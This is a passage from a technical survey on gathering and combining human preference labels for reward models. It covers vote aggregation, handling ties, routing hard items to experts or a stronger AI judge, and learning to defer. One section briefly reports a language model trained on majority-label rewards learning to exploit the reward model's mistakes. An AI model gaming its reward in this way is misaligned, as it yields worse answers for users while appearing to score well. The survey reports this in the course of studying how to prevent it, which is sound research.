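Methods that choose between relabelling an item and labelling a new one face the same problem. *Re-Active Learning* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2016) showed that standard active-learning methods perform poorly when they can also relabel items. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) scores labelled and unlabelled items on a single scale. The score is a weighted average of the classifier's probability for the current best label, a probability based on each annotator's vote, and an even split over all the labels. The item with the lowest score gets the next label. In tests on images and tabular data, ActiveLab trained more accurate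 classifiers with far fewer labels than popular alternatives.

ActiveLab gives more weight to annotators who agree with others, but it assumes one typical accuracy for all annotators and all items. Goh and Mueller say that its scores account for when another label on a heavily disputed item would be of little use, but whether they do depends on the number of possible labels. Suppose the typical accuracy is 0.7, the classifier is undecided and all weights are equal. With two possible labels, as in preference pairs, an item with one vote scores (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.7)/3 = 0.57, while an item with a four-to-three split scores (0.5 + 0.5 + 4 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3)/9 = 0.52. The item with the lower score is labelled first, so the disputed item gets an eighth vote before the other gets a second. With ten possible labels, the scores are 0.30 and 0.34, so the item with one vote gets the next vote instead.

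Al Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, spend part of the labelling budget (20% in their first experiment) on asking the same annotator to label some items again. They study deep neural networks that choose their own training examples, and assume that every item has the same error rate. With moderate noise, these networks, unlike the simpler learner in Uy's simulation, did worse than networks trained on randomly chosen examples. Relabelling improved the results, especially when a second classifier picked out the labels most likely to be wrong.

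The experiments are more convincing than the theory behind them. Al Forhad and Shi use a Poisson distribution to estimate the chance that an item stays mislabelled after several attempts. For an annotator who errs 40% of the time, their estimate is below 1% after three labels, whereas the majority-vote formula gives 35%. They also argue that asking one annotator repeatedly is equivalent to asking several, because the average error rate is the same, but that doesn't make the errors independent. A second look may catch a slip, but an annotator who can't follow the algebra in a flawed proof will probably miss the mistake again. They report that relabelling also helped under more complex noise, so the method may still be useful where slips are common.

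### Stopping when the votes agree

A developer can get the result of a three-person vote without always paying for three people, because the third vote can't change the outcome if the first two agree. If each person is correct with probability p, this takes an average of 2 + 2p(1 − p) votes per item, which is 2.18 at 90% accuracy and 2.48 at 60%. Dorner and Hardt suggest that this scheme could make repeated labels more competitive for comparing classifiers. By the same rough calculation as before, it still does worse than one label per item at 70% accuracy. It uses 2.42 labels per item, so chance variation grows by a factor of 1.56, while the measured gap grows by a factor of only 1.42.

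A more flexible rule keeps asking until one label leads by two votes. From a tie, the next two votes either agree, which ends the process, or cancel out. The final label is therefore right with probability p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), after an average of 2 / (p² + (1 − p)²) votes:

| One person's accuracy | Accuracy of the final label | Average votes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.8% | 2.4 |
| 70% | 84.5% | 3.4 |
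| 60% | 69.2% | 3.8 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 4.0 |
| 30% | 15.5% | 3.4 |

When people are right 70% of the time, this rule is slightly more accurate than a fixed vote of five people and uses about a third fewer votes on average. But it uses the most votes on items where people are guessing, and more votes can't improve those labels. It also doesn't detect misleading items. When people are right only 30% of the time, voting ends as quickly as at 70%, and the label looks just as well supported.

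*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) tests a related idea in simulation, collecting labels for each item until the estimated confidence in its label passes a threshold. With ten simulated annotators and a budget of 15,000 labels, the method labelled about 50% more examples when the annotators were accurate, but only 23% more when they were less reliable. The gain from early stopping on routed items is likely to be closer to 23%, or lower, because annotators tend to be less reliable on hard items.

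### Using the AI as one of the voters

The AI has already labelled every routed item, so its verdict can replace one of the human votes. In the scheme proposed by Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, one person labels the item without seeing the AI's verdict. If the two agree, their label stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Where h is a person's accuracy, m is the AI's, and all errors are independent:

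accuracy = hm + h²(1 − m) + hm(1 − h)

average number of people = 2 − [hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)]

The three terms of the accuracy formula correspond to the three ways to reach the right label: the first person and the AI are both right, only the first person is right and the second person agrees, or only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. The tree is more accurate than a three-person vote if the AI is more accurate than the average person. If the AI is less accurate, so is the tree, but it costs less than the vote.

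A good router selects items on which the AI is less accurate than people. On the routed sentences in the fact-checking study, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and unassisted individuals about 69%. If errors were independent, the tree would be right on 73.5% of these sentences and use an average of 1.46 people on each, while a three-person vote that stops early would be right on 77.1% and use 2.43 people. Compared with asking one person, the tree improves accuracy less than the vote does, but by more per extra person.

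Correlated errors could change this comparison. Berger and colleagues model them with one person who leads and others who sometimes copy. If everyone is 70% accurate and the other two voters each copy the leader half the time, a three-person vote is right 72% of the time, compared with 78% if all three vote independently. Annotators who work separately don't copy each other, but they can make the same mistake if they read the same unreliable web page. Adding an AI that makes different mistakes from people can then improve the vote more than its accuracy alone suggests.

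Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and whether defendants would be arrested again. In five of the six, people's decisions correlated more with each other's than with the AI's. The tree was between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person vote and needed 28–44% fewer human decisions. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on all six. The datasets cover whole tasks, not only the cases where the AI was unsure, so the results don't show how the tree would perform on items routed to people.

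Developers could also drop the router and use the tree on every item. This would catch some of the AI's confident mistakes, which a confidence threshold always misses, but at least one person would have to label each item. Using the tree only on routed items keeps most of the savings.

In either case, when the first person and the AI make the same mistake, the tree accepts the wrong label and no second person sees the item. In the fact-checking study, this would happen to about 15 of every 100 routed sentences.

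## Combining the labels and choosing the annotators

Suppose five people have labelled the pair of proofs. Two mathematicians, who are right on about 80% of such pairs, choose proof A. Three other annotators, who are right on about 60%, choose proof B. The developer has already paid for the votes and now has to turn them into a training target. Different rules give very different targets:

| Rule | Favoured answer | Training target for A | Margin the reward model learns |
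|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | B | 0 | As large as possible, for B |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | B | 0 | As large as possible, for B |
| Votes weighted by log-odds | A | 1 | As large as possible, for A |
| Probability that A is correct | A | 0.83 | 1.56, for A |
| Vote share (soft label) | B | 0.40 | 0.41, for B |

### Weighting the votes

A majority vote is the best rule when annotators are equally accurate, better than chance and independent. On hard items it fails if most people are misled, or if weak annotators outnumber strong ones, as they do here.

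*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), an overview of collective decision-making for AI, describes a common refinement that weights annotators by their estimated reliability. Suppose three annotators with 60% accuracy choose B and two with 80% accuracy choose A. If each vote is weighted by accuracy, B still wins, by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. But if errors are independent and neither answer is more likely in advance, the correct weight is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the annotator's accuracy. A vote is then worth 0.41 at 60% accuracy and 1.39 at 80%, so A wins by 2.77 to 1.22. This rule also gives no weight to an annotator who guesses at random, who would get half a vote if weighted by accuracy.

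A majority vote of these five annotators would be right on 81.5% of pairs, and a vote with log-odds weights would be right on 84.7%. The two rules disagree only when both mathematicians oppose all three others, which happens on 5% of pairs. If harder items reduced the mathematicians' accuracy to 60% and the others' to 52%, the majority vote would be right on 59.7% of pairs and the weighted vote on 61.4%. Weighting therefore adds little on very hard items, even for a developer who knows everyone's accuracy.

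The developer usually has to estimate each annotator's accuracy. Suppose the three weaker annotators always choose the neater proof, so they always agree with each other but are right only 60% of the time. The Dawid-Skene model, which infers accuracy from agreement, would rate them as almost perfect. The mathematicians would match them on only 56% of pairs, so the model would rate the mathematicians as little better than chance. Weighting the annotators by these ratings would produce the same labels as a majority vote among all five, but it would be worse because the developer would also be nearly certain that those labels were correct.

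Adding a difficulty term can raise or lower Proof A's probability, depending on how the model treats difficulty. In GLAD, halving an item's easiness halves every annotator's log-odds weight, which lowers A's probability from 83% to 69%. The model by Han and colleagues instead subtracts difficulty from ability. In its simplest form, a difficulty of 0.41 reduces the weaker annotators' weight to zero and raises A's probability to 88%. At higher difficulties, their votes for B count as evidence for A. We can't tell from five votes which formula is right for this pair.

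### Probabilities as training targets

A label's vote share estimates the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would pick it, while its posterior under a model such as Dawid-Skene estimates the probability that it is correct. If 40 annotators are each 60% accurate and split 24 to 16, the majority label has a vote share of 0.60 and a posterior of 0.96. A reward model would learn a margin of 0.41 from the vote share and 3.24 from the posterior. The smaller margin is right for two poems of nearly equal quality, but the larger one is better for a valid proof that many annotators couldn't follow.

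*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) tests both kinds of target and a third, which applies the softmax function to the vote counts. With two labels, softmax depends only on the difference between the counts, so a single vote, a 3–2 split and a 30–29 split all give the leading answer a probability of 0.73. This is a strange way to treat hard items, because we learn far more about a close pair from 59 votes than from one.

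Vote shares need to come from a fair sample of the people whose preferences matter. Even then, they fail when a hard item misleads most of the sample, because the target favours the wrong answer. With a fair sample, vote shares make better use of divided votes than single labels do. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that training on one randomly drawn vote at a time has the same objective, on average, as training on the vote share. But the random draws add noise to each training step, and the noise grows as annotators disagree more.

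*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) has the newest direct comparison of reward models trained on vote shares with those trained on majority labels, using datasets with several annotators per pair. On RewardBench, the models trained on vote shares scored lower with the MultiPref dataset (71.7% against 75.9%) and higher with HelpSteer3 (79.4% against 77.7%). On a second benchmark, they scored higher with both datasets, by 2.2 and 0.6 points.

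The difference between the two kinds of target was clearer in reinforcement learning. Fang and colleagues found that the MultiPref reward models performed similarly when used to pick the best of several answers. But when the same models were used to train a language model, the reward model built on majority labels soon led to worse answers, as the language model learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This fits the earlier point that reinforcement learning depends on the size of the margins, whereas picking the best answer depends only on how the answers rank.

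Their method predicts both an average score and a variance for each answer, so that it can distinguish pairs of similar quality from pairs that people disagree about. To estimate both, it adds rough quality ratings from another AI. This raised RewardBench accuracy on MultiPref to as much as 82.1%, but the ratings also gave the model information that the simpler models did not have. On the second benchmark, the version that scored 82.1% did worse than plain vote shares.

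*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025), a study outside reward modelling, found that training classifiers on vote distributions matched or improved accuracy on three datasets. It also brought predictions 32% closer to the annotators' distribution, by a standard measure of divergence. The paper limits its argument to legitimate disagreement, which does not include disagreement caused by misreading a proof.

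When annotators disagree over values, as with the letter about assisted dying, a single reward function has to give one compromise score, even if the vote share is perfectly accurate. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead learns several reward functions whose preferences together reflect the split among annotators. Each function can then be used to train a different language model with a coherent viewpoint.

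### Ties and "cannot tell"

Annotators can also express doubt directly. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) give a tie a target of 0.5 and use the ordinary log-loss. Their key assumption is that the labels are right on average. For example, if 80% of people would prefer A, annotators could say "A" 60% of the time and "tie" 40% of the time. The labels would still average 0.8, but the variance of one label would be 0.06, compared with 0.16 if annotators had to choose A or B. To make intermediate labels meaningful, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer.

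In tests by Liu and colleagues, allowing ties raised a small Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench from 76.7% to 80.2%. But they generated the labels from a strong reward model's probabilities, so the labels were guaranteed to fit their assumption. Human annotators might say "tie" to avoid a difficult decision.

A second experiment, more relevant to routing, held the number of training pairs fixed and varied the share of ties. Accuracy changed little as the share rose from zero to 75%, but at 100% it fell to chance or below, because a reward model can fit every tied label by giving all answers the same score. A developer who trains only on routed pairs could end up with nearly all ties, and would need to mix in some clear pairs.

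"Cannot tell" should mean something different from "tie". Suppose a valid proof is better by a margin of 2, so 88% of people who can follow it prefer it, but 60% of annotators can't follow it. If those annotators guess, the valid proof gets 65% of the votes on average, and the learned margin is 0.63. Recording their answers as ties gives the same average. If they answer "cannot tell" and the developer ignores those answers, the share returns to 88% and the margin to 2. This works only if annotators know when they can't follow a proof, and those misled by neat layout usually won't.

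Some models predict ties explicitly. The Rao-Kupper model of 1967 assumes that people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold α:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(margin − α)

P(B preferred) = sigmoid(−margin − α)

The remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson's 1970 model instead keeps the odds between A and B at their Bradley-Terry values, so a developer who discards ties still gets the correct margin from the remaining votes. Under Rao-Kupper, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out, the remaining votes no longer follow the logistic formula. If equally good answers tie half the time under Rao-Kupper, discarding ties makes a margin of 2 look like 2.8.

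The evidence favours labelling ties as ties when training the model. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which presents a method for generating video, reports that the ordinary loss often gives tied pairs sizeable margins, while a tie-aware loss keeps those margins near zero. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with DPO on translation and summarisation. Adding near-tied pairs with a forced winner made ordinary DPO perform worse, while tie-aware versions avoided this decline and kept the model closer to its starting point.

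Leaving the ties out also had a drawback. In one translation test, the DPO model trained only on clear pairs gave new tied pairs margins with a standard deviation of 13.2, larger than its average margin of 8.2 on clear pairs. With the Rao-Kupper version, the standard deviation on tied pairs was 1.3 and the average margin on clear pairs was 2.9. Chen and colleagues used automatic quality scores to find the translation ties, so the test doesn't measure how well people would identify them.

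### A method that weights by reliability

Huang and colleagues, in their July 2026 paper on inconsistent feedback, combine several of these ideas in a method called RGPO:

1. Convert each vote to A, B or tie, and fit a Dawid-Skene model with those three labels.
2. Keep the most probable label for each pair, and drop the pair if that label is a tie.
3. Score each annotator's reliability as the average of three accuracies, one for each correct label.
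4. Weight the votes for A and B by these scores, and calculate the entropy H of the result.
5. Multiply the pair's DPO loss by ½(tanh(1 − H) + 1), so that agreement counts for more.

Steps 2 and 4 can conflict. On the five votes about the proofs, step 2 would pick A with 83% probability if ties were impossible. Step 4 uses accuracy weights, which give A a 47% share, so the entropy is close to the maximum. The published formula would give the pair a weight of 0.50, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous pair, so an evenly divided pair keeps more than half the influence of a unanimous one. An appendix mentions normalising the weights, which might widen that range.

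Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, labeled by 227 annotators, and 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. They added it to DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO, using two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The baselines weighted all votes equally. RGPO improved 32 of 36 benchmark results, 15 of them significantly. With Llama-3-8B and DPO on MultiPref, the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gains came with SimPO, including some gains over baselines that had collapsed. Llama's AlpacaEval win rate after SimPO training on HelpSteer2 rose from 12.3% to 25.6%, still below the 31.6% it had before any preference training.

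The paper says that the reliability scores "account for the difficulty of comparison tasks", so annotators who label many ambiguous pairs aren't unfairly penalised. But the model has no difficulty term, so it can still penalise them. Suppose two annotators each label 90% of clear pairs and 60% of close pairs correctly. If clear pairs make up 80% of the first annotator's work and 20% of the second's, their overall accuracies are 84% and 66%. Even if the model inferred every correct label, it would estimate these accuracies and rate the second annotator as less reliable. Uncertain labels reduce the penalty for a single dissenting vote, but they don't remove the bias.

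The score also depends on how annotators use ties. An annotator who is right on every clear pair but never votes "tie" scores zero on one of the three accuracies, so the average can't exceed 0.67. The mean score on MultiPref was 0.646. HelpSteer2 has no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues used each vote's position in the data as a stand-in for a person.

Much of RGPO's benefit may come from dropping pairs. It classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting, and therefore trained on 19% fewer pairs. Training time also fell by about 19%, which the paper presents as a gain in efficiency. Gao and colleagues had already found that removing difficult pairs can improve DPO. Huang and colleagues found that RGPO did better than a filter based on annotators' stated confidence, but that filter removed only 4% of individual annotations. A fairer test would have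 been a filter that dropped as many pairs as RGPO did, choosing those with the most divided votes.

When a router has sent only hard items to annotators, this rule could discard even more of the labels the developer paid for.

### Counting the AI as one more vote

A developer might also add the AI's label to the human votes. In the fact-checking study, the AI was 60.5% accurate on the routed sentences, against about 69% for one unassisted person. If votes are weighted by the log-odds of their accuracy, the AI's vote counts about half as much as a person's, so it can break a tie between two people but can't overturn a two-to-one majority.

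Correlated errors further reduce the value of the AI's label. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and the AI 60%. If they agree and their errors are independent, the label has a 78% chance of being right. With an error correlation of 0.29, the level implied by the mixed-task study by Xu and colleagues, the chance is 72%, barely better than the person alone. A Dawid-Skene model would still give an estimate close to 78%. Counting repeated runs of the same AI as separate votes would let its mistakes outweigh the human labels.

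Average accuracy is also a poor measure of bias. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) cites a formal result that even a 95% accurate AI annotator can distort a statistical analysis if its errors are related to the variables under study. Something similar could happen in reward learning. If people split two to two on many pairs and the AI always casts the fifth vote for the longer answer, that answer gets 0.6 of the votes on each of those pairs. The reward model then learns a 0.41-point bonus for length that the human votes didn't contain.

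### Giving the hardest items to the best annotators

Choosing who labels each item can prevent some errors before anyone has to combine votes. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues, 2025) proposes OLAS, a method that collects one label per item and gives the most uncertain items to the most accurate annotators.

OLAS uses a noise function that estimates how likely a label is to be wrong. The function must increase with the item's entropy e and decrease with the annotator's accuracy a. The simplest one in the paper is e × (1 − a). Suppose two items have entropies of 0.6 and 0.2, and two annotators have accuracies of 90% and 60%. Giving the harder item to the better annotator produces noise of 0.06 for the harder item and 0.08 for the easier one. The reverse assignment produces 0.24 and 0.02.

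Ahadi and colleagues aim to minimise the largest noise value on any item. They prove that this can be done for any valid noise function by sorting items by uncertainty and annotators by accuracy, then matching them in order up to each annotator's capacity. OLAS also rejects any match whose estimated noise exceeds a limit, so it may skip the hardest items.

Minimising the worst case can increase the total number of errors. Suppose a strong annotator is right 55% of the time on a very hard item and 90% on a moderate one, while a weak annotator is right 50% and 65% of the time. OLAS gives the very hard item to the strong annotator, for an expected 0.80 errors across the two items. Swapping the annotators would reduce that to 0.60. When an item is so hard that skill barely helps, it is better to give the strong annotator an item where skill helps more.

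In simulations on five public datasets with two noise functions, OLAS scored highest in nine of ten comparisons. But the test heavily favoured OLAS, because the simulation made a label wrong whenever its noise value reached 0.2, and OLAS rejected matches with values above 0.2. OLAS therefore received almost no wrong labels. Ahadi and colleagues acknowledge that the two thresholds aren't independent. With the simpler noise function, annotators with a nominal accuracy above about 71% never made a mistake on the two-class datasets.

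A test with partly real labels gave more modest results. Forty-four online workers had each labelled the genres of some clips in a set of 700 music clips, and Ahadi and colleagues simulated the missing answers. OLAS scored 0.682, slightly below the 0.690 for choosing uncertain clips and assigning them to the best workers. Assigning uncertain clips at random scored 0.671. Majority voting scored 0.577, but it used every available worker on each clip and so covered far fewer clips. On warranty claims from Ford, with simulated technicians, OLAS's lead over majority voting was only 0.002 and could easily be chance.

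OLAS also requires an estimate of each annotator's accuracy. Ahadi and colleagues estimated it for the music workers using 140 clips with trusted labels, but a single accuracy figure can't show that one person is good at algebra and another at medicine. When each item gets only one label, nobody catches the errors of an annotator who lacks the right knowledge. A poor early estimate may also keep a capable annotator on easy items.

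### When one expert is worth several lay annotators

Suppose an expert is right on 80% of the routed items. The number of lay votes needed to match that gives the most a developer should pay for the expert, if lay annotators make independent errors and are equally accurate on every item:

| Accuracy of one lay annotator | Lay votes needed to reach at least 80% |
|---|---|
| 75% | 3 |
| 70% | 5 |
| 65% | 7 |
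| 60% | 17 |
| 50% or less | No number is enough |

If a lay vote costs $1, the expert is worth up to about $17 per item when lay annotators are 60% accurate, but no more than $5 when they are 70% accurate. Shared misconceptions raise the expert's value because they limit the accuracy of even a very large lay panel. But an expert is worth little if the two answers hardly differ in quality.

A developer can also ask two lay annotators first and send only their disagreements to an expert. If lay accuracy is 70%, expert accuracy is 85%, and errors are independent, the final labels would be 84.7% accurate. At $1 per lay vote and $10 per expert label, the average cost is $6.20 per item, compared with $10 for sending every item to the expert. If lay accuracy falls to 60%, the average cost rises to $6.80 and accuracy drops to 76.8%, because the two lay annotators agree on a wrong answer for 16%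 of items and the expert never sees them.

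## Choosing items by what humans can answer

Besides adding votes, improving aggregation or finding better annotators, a developer can change which items the router sends to people. A human label is useful if it gives the reward model new information or corrects the AI, and the AI's uncertainty about an item doesn't guarantee that a label will do either.

### How much one label is worth

Fisher information measures how much one label narrows the estimate of an unknown quantity, here a pair's margin. If q is the probability that a label favours answer A, then:

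information = (rate at which q changes with the margin)² / (q × (1 − q))

The numerator is large when a small change in the margin would noticeably change the labels. The denominator is the variance of one label. After n labels, the standard error of the estimated margin is about 1 / √(n × information).

If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, q equals p = sigmoid(margin), which changes at the rate p(1 − p). The formula then simplifies:

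information = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

This gives 0.25 at a margin of 0 and 0.105 at a margin of 2. Close pairs are therefore the best to send if annotators make no extra errors and the developer wants to know each pair's own margin.

If extra flips occur at a rate e, the earlier formula for noisy labels gives q = e + (1 − 2e)p, which changes at the rate (1 − 2e) × p(1 − p), so:

information = (1 − 2e)² × [p(1 − p)]² / [q(1 − q)]

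| | Close pair | Easier pair |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | 0 | 2 |
| Information without extra flips | 0.25 | 0.105 |
| Labels needed for a standard error of 0.5 | 16 | 38 |
| Rate of extra flips | 30% | 5% |
| Information with extra flips | 0.04 | 0.067 |
| Labels needed for a standard error of 0.5 | 100 | 59 |

At these error rates, the easier pair is the better one to send to annotators. With the easier pair's flip rate at 5%, the close pair is the better choice only if its flip rate is below about 24%.

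The calculation assumes that the developer knows the flip rates. Labels that are flipped 70% of the time give as much information as labels that are flipped 30% of the time, but only if the developer knows that most of them are reversed. Otherwise, the developer will learn the wrong preference.

Reward models also rarely learn about one pair in isolation. In *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), the information from a pair depends on p(1 − p), where p is the probability that an annotator picks the better answer, and on how much the two answers differ in the features the reward model uses. If validity is the only feature and its true weight is 1, the margin equals the difference in validity, and the information about that weight is the squared difference times p(1 − p). A pair that differs by 0.1 gives only 0.0025, while a pair that differs by 2 gives 0.42. The information is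 greatest at a difference of about 2.4, where annotators pick the better answer 92% of the time.

Close pairs can still be worth labeling when the two responses differ in large ways that offset each other. A valid but curt proof and a flawed but friendly one might have similar scores, and a label on that pair helps the model learn how to weigh validity against tone.

Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules using three language models and Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. One rule, entropy sampling, applied the uncertainty sampling from Uy's simulation to preference pairs. Another, D-optimal selection, chose batches that combined uncertain outcomes with varied differences between answers. D-optimal selection and a variant that took earlier labels into account ranked answers best and gave the most stable results. The labels came from other reward models, so they didn't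 include the extra errors people make on close pairs. Those errors would probably have hurt entropy sampling further.

D-optimal selection takes little computation, but it needs features that already capture what matters about an answer. It also worked better with small batches and frequent retraining, which is inconvenient for a developer whose data vendor delivers labels once a week.

### Asking easy questions

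Robotics researchers encountered this problem before language-model developers did. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that needs to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. The robot initially treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. A popular method called volume removal chooses the question that should eliminate the most possibilities, so the robot asks whether its owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a difference few people could detect. Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking the owner to choose between two identical options is also optimal under this method.

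Their alternative chooses questions by information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the person's answer − uncertainty that would remain if the person's preferences were known

Suppose an AI thinks each answer in a pair is equally likely to be better, so its uncertainty about the label is one bit. If people pick the better answer 95% of the time, the label provides 0.71 bits. If they pick it 70% of the time, it provides 0.12 bits, and if they guess, it provides none. A router that measures only the AI's uncertainty would give pairs of all three kinds the same priority.

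Bıyık and colleagues tested information gain and volume removal with 15 people on simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them. Information gain needs about as much computing as volume removal. It can also subtract from each question's value a penalty for asking it, and stop when no remaining question is worth asking.

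The main difficulty is predicting which items people can answer. Bıyık and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula, which would treat a valid proof and a badly flawed one as an easy pair even if most annotators couldn't follow the algebra. To use the method on such items, a developer would first have to measure human accuracy on different kinds of item.

More recent work on language models also supports choosing items by information gain when labels are scarce. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that its information-gain method produced more varied and higher-quality annotations under a tight budget. With a nearly unlimited budget, a second method that combined comparisons into an overall ranking gave more stable results than random pairs.

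### Sending items where people have an advantage

A developer who keeps the AI's labels on the remaining items also needs to know whether a person would label each routed item better than the AI. Methods for estimating this are called learning to defer.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a melanoma detector that is unreliable on a type without pigment. A confidence threshold would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues prove that deferring by confidence and deferring by comparative accuracy can be made equivalent if the human's expected error is the same for every case, but under Premise 2 that error varies between cases.

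Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the rule that minimises total errors when human labels are free:

send the item to a person if P(person is right) ≥ P(AI's best label is right)

Both probabilities are for that particular item. If human labels cost money, the person's advantage must also be large enough to justify the price. With a fixed budget, the developer should send people the items where their advantage is largest.

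Suppose the budget covers one of these two items:

| Item | AI's chance of being right | Person's chance of being right | Person's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long proofs | 55% | 50% | −5 points |
| Two opening years for a railway station | 70% | 95% | +25 points |

A confidence threshold sends the proofs to a human, because the AI is less confident about them. This gives an expected 1.20 correct labels, fewer than the 1.25 from having the AI label both items. Sending the railway question to a human instead gives 1.50.

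Mozannar and Sontag train a classifier and a router together by adding "defer" as an extra output beside the ordinary labels. For each training item, the loss is:

loss = −log P(correct label) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log P(defer)

With enough data and a flexible model, each label's output becomes its probability of being correct divided by 1 + h, where h is the person's chance of being right. The output for "defer" becomes h / (1 + h). Because all the outputs share a denominator, choosing the largest applies the rule. For the proofs, the two labels have outputs of 0.37 and 0.30 and "defer" has 0.33, so the AI keeps the pair. For the railway question, "defer" has the largest output, at 0.49.

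Training the two parts together can also help a small model specialise in items that people find difficult. A developer who uses another company's model and can't retrain it doesn't get this benefit.

The main cost of the training method is its data, since it assumes a representative sample of items, each with a correct label and a human label. At $1 for an ordinary label and $10 for an expert's reference label, 1,000 such items would cost $11,000 before the router saved any money. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reduces the labeling needed by using a small set of labels from each expert to predict how that expert would label other items. These predictions are least reliable where an expert's accuracy changes in ways the small set doesn't show.

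*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a router that assigns each preference annotation to either people or a language model, and reports better annotation quality. Such a router is closer to what reward learning needs than a threshold on the AI's confidence.

However, a better rule can't help where people are no more accurate than the AI. In the mixed-task study by Xu and colleagues, where the AI's confidence poorly predicted its mistakes, the human majority was more accurate than the AI on only one of the eight sources, a deception task called Hidden Agenda, and by only one item out of 60. A rule using only each source's average accuracy would have sent people almost nothing.

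### Sending uncertain items to a stronger AI

Another option is to send uncertain items to a more capable AI. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a fast reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B and a slower judge, DeepSeek-R1, that reasons before giving its verdict.

Xu and colleagues' router separates two reasons for uncertainty. A pair may be a close call, or it may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The router measures unfamiliarity by how far the pair's features lie from those of the training pairs, and sends the most unfamiliar pairs to the judge. The researchers expect the judge to help less with close calls, because that uncertainty comes from human preferences themselves.

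They tested the method on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which differences in style can mislead a reward model. These are the percentages of pairs labelled correctly:

| Share sent to the judge | RewardBench, unfamiliar pairs | RewardBench, random pairs | RM-Bench, unfamiliar pairs | RM-Bench, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 87.3 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| About 10% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
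| About 43% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 92.3 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, sending the judge only the unfamiliar pairs, 42.5% of the total, recovered most of the judge's advantage and took 609 seconds, compared with 1,113 seconds for judging every pair. Judging the same number of random pairs took 541 seconds, which suggests that the unfamiliar pairs were harder for the judge too.

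The gains were smaller when Xu and colleagues used the method to train a language model. The win rate on Arena-Hard was 28.1% with no judge, 29.8% when the method sent about 18% of pairs to the judge, and 28.5% when a similar number of pairs were chosen at random.

A stronger AI judge suits items that are hard because the first AI lacks knowledge or reasoning ability, but not contested requests, where the developer wants to know what people prefer. The two AIs may also share a bias, such as favouring longer answers. Xu and colleagues treat the judge's choice as nearly certain unless the judge declares a tie, so a shared bias would enter training as a strong preference.

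Experts can also use difficult items to improve the AI's instructions. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts give feedback on cases that divide several language models, and the models use it to revise their codebook, the written rules for labelling. The revised codebook outperformed one that experts developed by hand. Each rule applies to many items, so one expert judgement can improve many labels, or spoil them if it leads to a mistaken rule.

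### Labelling easier items and relying on generalisation

Developers could also ask people only about items they can label well and rely on the trained model to generalise to harder ones. For example, annotators could compare short proofs that take five minutes to check. The reward model would then have to apply the same preference for validity to long proofs.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found early evidence for this approach. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model could get from easy data:

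share recovered = (accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training)

If a model's accuracy on hard test questions is 50% without training, 60% after training on hard data and 58% after training on easy data, the easy data recovers 80% of the benefit of training on hard data. Across four question-answering datasets, easy data usually recovered 70–100% of this benefit.

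When Hase and colleagues gave hard questions twice the error rate of easy ones, easy data became preferable on science and mathematics questions once the error rates reached 10% for easy data and 20% for hard data. People's error rates in the DeepMind fact-checking study were about 18% on kept sentences and 29% on routed ones. These rates are high enough to make the comparison relevant, but their ratio is less than two to one.

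These experiments used either 8 to 10 examples in a prompt or at most a few hundred for training. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples drew out knowledge the model already had. Generalisation weakened as the gap in difficulty grew. For college questions, the share recovered fell from 74% with eighth-grade examples to 57% with third-grade ones.

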